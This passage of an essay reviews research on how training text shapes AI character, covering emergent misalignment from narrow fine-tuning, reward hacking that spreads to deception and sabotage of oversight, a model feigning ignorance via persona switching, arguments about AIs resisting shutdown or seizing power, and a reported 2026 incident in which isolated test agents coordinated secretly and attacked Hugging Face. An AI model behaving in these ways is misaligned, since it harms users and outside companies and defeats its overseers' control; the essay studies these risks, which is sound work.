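The good examples clearly helped, even in situations they didn't cover. The harm from bad portrayals is less certain. Tice and colleagues presented the two answers in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first answer, would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 45% and the model with extra bad examples scored 51%, both close to that baseline. The best evidence of harm is that removing discussion of AI lowered the score to 31%.

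The benefit of good examples survived some post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. But after post-training, the model trained on extra accounts of badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, so such accounts don't simply make a model behave worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to plenty of bad behavior may make it easier to train that behavior out of a model. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

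Good portrayals can also be easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a dispatcher chooses ships for trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules instead of maximizing profit, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the sample decisions favored profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

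### How a narrow fault spreads

An exact copy of a clerk who backdates payments would backdate payments and otherwise do her job, but a language model trained on her records might change in other ways too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

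Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When GPT-4o had been trained on wrong advice about cars and was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because people checking the training data are more likely to miss subtle errors.

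Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and subject. After training on good answers in the same subjects, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

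Persona selection offers an explanation, as a small calculation illustrates. Suppose the model starts with a 98.9% probability that the Assistant is careful, 1% that it is careless, and 0.1% that it is malicious, and that these characters write insecure code without being asked 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. After two insecure programs, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the Assistant is malicious at about 91%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. Marks and colleagues describe a matching result. When researchers trained the model on the same programs but changed the prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, it did not become broadly misaligned.

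The calculation also predicts that after thousands of examples, the malicious character would be almost certain and the model would answer maliciously nearly every time. Vetter and colleagues measured much lower rates, so the explanation is too simple, and training must be doing more than choosing between whole characters.

Still, the bad characters do seem to come from pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Vetter and colleagues identified features, or patterns of internal activity, that the harmful training had strengthened. Artificially strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. To find out what such features represent, they searched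 a million web documents for the ones that activated them most. These included recurring stories about villains, domination and the harmful use of power. (The companies don't publish their training data, so the documents came from an open collection.)

Training on those human-written documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. One possible reason is that answers in the Assistant's voice are evidence about the Assistant, which a story about a villain is not. The AI's phrasing could also be responsible, and Vetter and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

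These results are somewhat reassuring for a company that wants to train a model on its clerk's records, since a human produced those records. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or training left it slightly incoherent. However, behavior cloning turns the records into situations followed by the assistant's actions, which is closer to the format that caused misalignment. If misalignment occurs, it may be easy to undo. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that Wang and colleagues could measure.

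### Decent people in positions nobody has held

Even if developers avoided all these problems and made the Assistant a faithful copy of a decent person, it would be in a position no person has ever held.

Much of what keeps human organizations honest depends on somebody disagreeing, but copies tend to make the same decision. Many companies, for example, require two people to approve a large payment. If one clerk in 100 would approve a certain fraudulent payment, two clerks who decide independently would both approve it once in 10,000 cases. Two copies of one clerk that always respond alike would both approve it once in 100. A thousand copies would make the same number of bad decisions on average as a thousand different clerks, but would make them all at once.

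Copies have an advantage over people because developers can test them in thousands of simulated emergencies before giving them any authority. But a simulation can't reproduce every feature of real power, and a capable copy may be able to tell that it is being tested.

Even decent people lack some traits that developers want in an AI. Most people would resist being killed or having their values rewritten, and few would blame them. Developers want an AI that lets them switch it off and retrain it. Marks and colleagues list other desirable traits that are rare in fiction, such as being able to coordinate with many copies of oneself and being comfortable without lasting memory. They also warn that a humanlike Assistant might regard its work as forced labor, and that the model might then portray it as resentful enough to sabotage its developer.

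Their remedy is to write the missing character. Developers can add stories about AIs with these traits to the training text, and Anthropic's published constitution for Claude is partly an attempt to describe such a character. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest this could help. But it gives up part of imitation's appeal. The argument that an imitator won't take over the world because no human ever has doesn't cover a recently invented character, which has no record of behavior outside the documents that describe it.

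### How human the motives need to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI can have somewhat strange motives and still be safe. Shortly before joining Anthropic, he made this argument in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, at least one of which will be open-ended, meaning that more power and resources always help to satisfy it. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would take over and create a world that humans would consider worthless.

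Carlsmith agrees that an AI's motives may well be alien. But he thinks the argument assumes that they must be exactly right, which he thinks is necessary only if the AI pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. For that purpose, the most important motives are about the AI's own actions. Similarly, a person who won't lie rejects a statement because it is a lie, not because she is trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. She may refuse to lie today even if that leads her to tell five lies later.

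He compares this to recognizing cats. An image classifier may have a strange concept of a cat, which specially altered pictures can expose, and still label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly. The strangeness would matter far more if someone used the classifier to search for the most catlike image, because the search would find the places where its concept differs most from ours. Rejecting rogue options is more like labeling photographs than like running that search. An AI might have a concept of "schmonesty" that differs slightly from honesty, but the difference does no harm if the two agree whenever a lie would help the AI gain power.

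Human text helps because it teaches a language model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start shaping the model's behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but left them with other desires. But Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have aimed human motives directly at spreading genes, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently.

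He concedes that an AI pursuing a long-term goal while obeying a rule against lying may find a way to seize power without lying, or may give the rule too little weight when a lie would be very useful. He also concedes that an AI that behaves well while it has no real chance to do harm may behave differently once it has one. This problem would be worse if the AI were deliberately deceiving its testers. He calls relying on superintelligent AIs with alien drives extremely dangerous, and wants to use less powerful AIs to find a better method first.

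The distinction between choosing actions and maximizing outcomes is persuasive, and it supports the hope that a slightly wrong copy of a person would only be odd. But experiments with trained models suggest that the strength of a motive is a bigger problem than its exact content. Baines and colleagues used 164 examples to train a dispatcher to choose profit. It could still explain the charter and seems to have understood it well enough, but it had stopped acting on it.

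### What reward training does to the inheritance

Training by reward gives a model only a score, with no text to copy, so it is useful for finding out whether bad characters come from the training examples or were already in the model. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with automatic graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice. The model became misaligned well beyond those subjects, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on another persona, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". A score contains far too little information to describe such a character, so Wang and colleagues think the training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

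Few developers would reward wrong advice on purpose, but many accidentally reward cheating. When a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that it deceived people more and was more likely to sabotage their oversight, but they found no broad misalignment. Vetter and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found a wider effect, in which flawed rewards, and even some that seemed harmless, led to emergent misalignment. These results suggest that learning to cheat can make other misconduct more likely, though how far it spreads varies between experiments.

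The misconduct may not show up in conversation. Baines and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues of a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, which took destructive actions to obtain reward but was indistinguishable from the comparison model in chat tests. Most experiments on emergent misalignment measure answers to questions, so they could miss a model like this one.

Reward training can also weaken good motives that a model learned from text. In another of their dispatcher experiments, Baines and colleagues used a different model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They took one version trained on text about the charter and one without that training, then trained both on decisions in which the charter and profit agreed. When this later training was by imitation, the version trained on the charter text was 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter when it conflicted with profit.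 When it was by reward, with no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both versions favored profit. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing profit.

Marks and colleagues describe how reward training could make a model mislead users even when none of the characters it plays is dishonest. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then reward the model for claiming to know nothing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the user is still misled, but a test of each character's honesty would find nothing wrong, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never lies.

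### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behavior the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

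The attack shows that starting from human text does not by itself make a system safe. These models had learned from a great deal of writing by people who disapprove of breaking into companies, and more than half of the agents did it anyway. They weren't faithfully imitating how most professionals behave, since very few human security testers would attack an outside company in the middle of an exam to find out how the examiner was marking it.

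However, these agents were not pure imitators, so the attack doesn't show that imitation failed. OpenAI had also trained its models by reward, which would be expected to encourage an interest in how the scoring works. People often have this interest too. Students try to guess what examiners want, and training text includes many accounts of hackers who break into systems to see how they work. The test also called for hacking skill, which may have made attacking seem more appropriate. Neither report separates these influences.

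The fact that 700 of the 1,200 agents attacked also doesn't mean that each had a 58% chance of attacking by itself. On average, each agent had sent the others almost 60 messages and files. Once a few had started, the others were reading about an attack in progress, and language models tend to continue in the manner of what they have just read. A handful of unusual agents might have been enough to start it. The message board also let the agents coordinate with huge numbers of near-identical copies, a position no human demonstrator has ever been in.

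No imitation-only system took the same test, so nobody knows whether one would have behaved better. A researcher could put a base model, or an imitator of professional security testers, in a sealed copy of the test and compare it with versions given increasing amounts of reward training. The imitator would have to be skilled enough to carry out the attack, because otherwise the researcher couldn't tell whether it would have attacked if it were able to.
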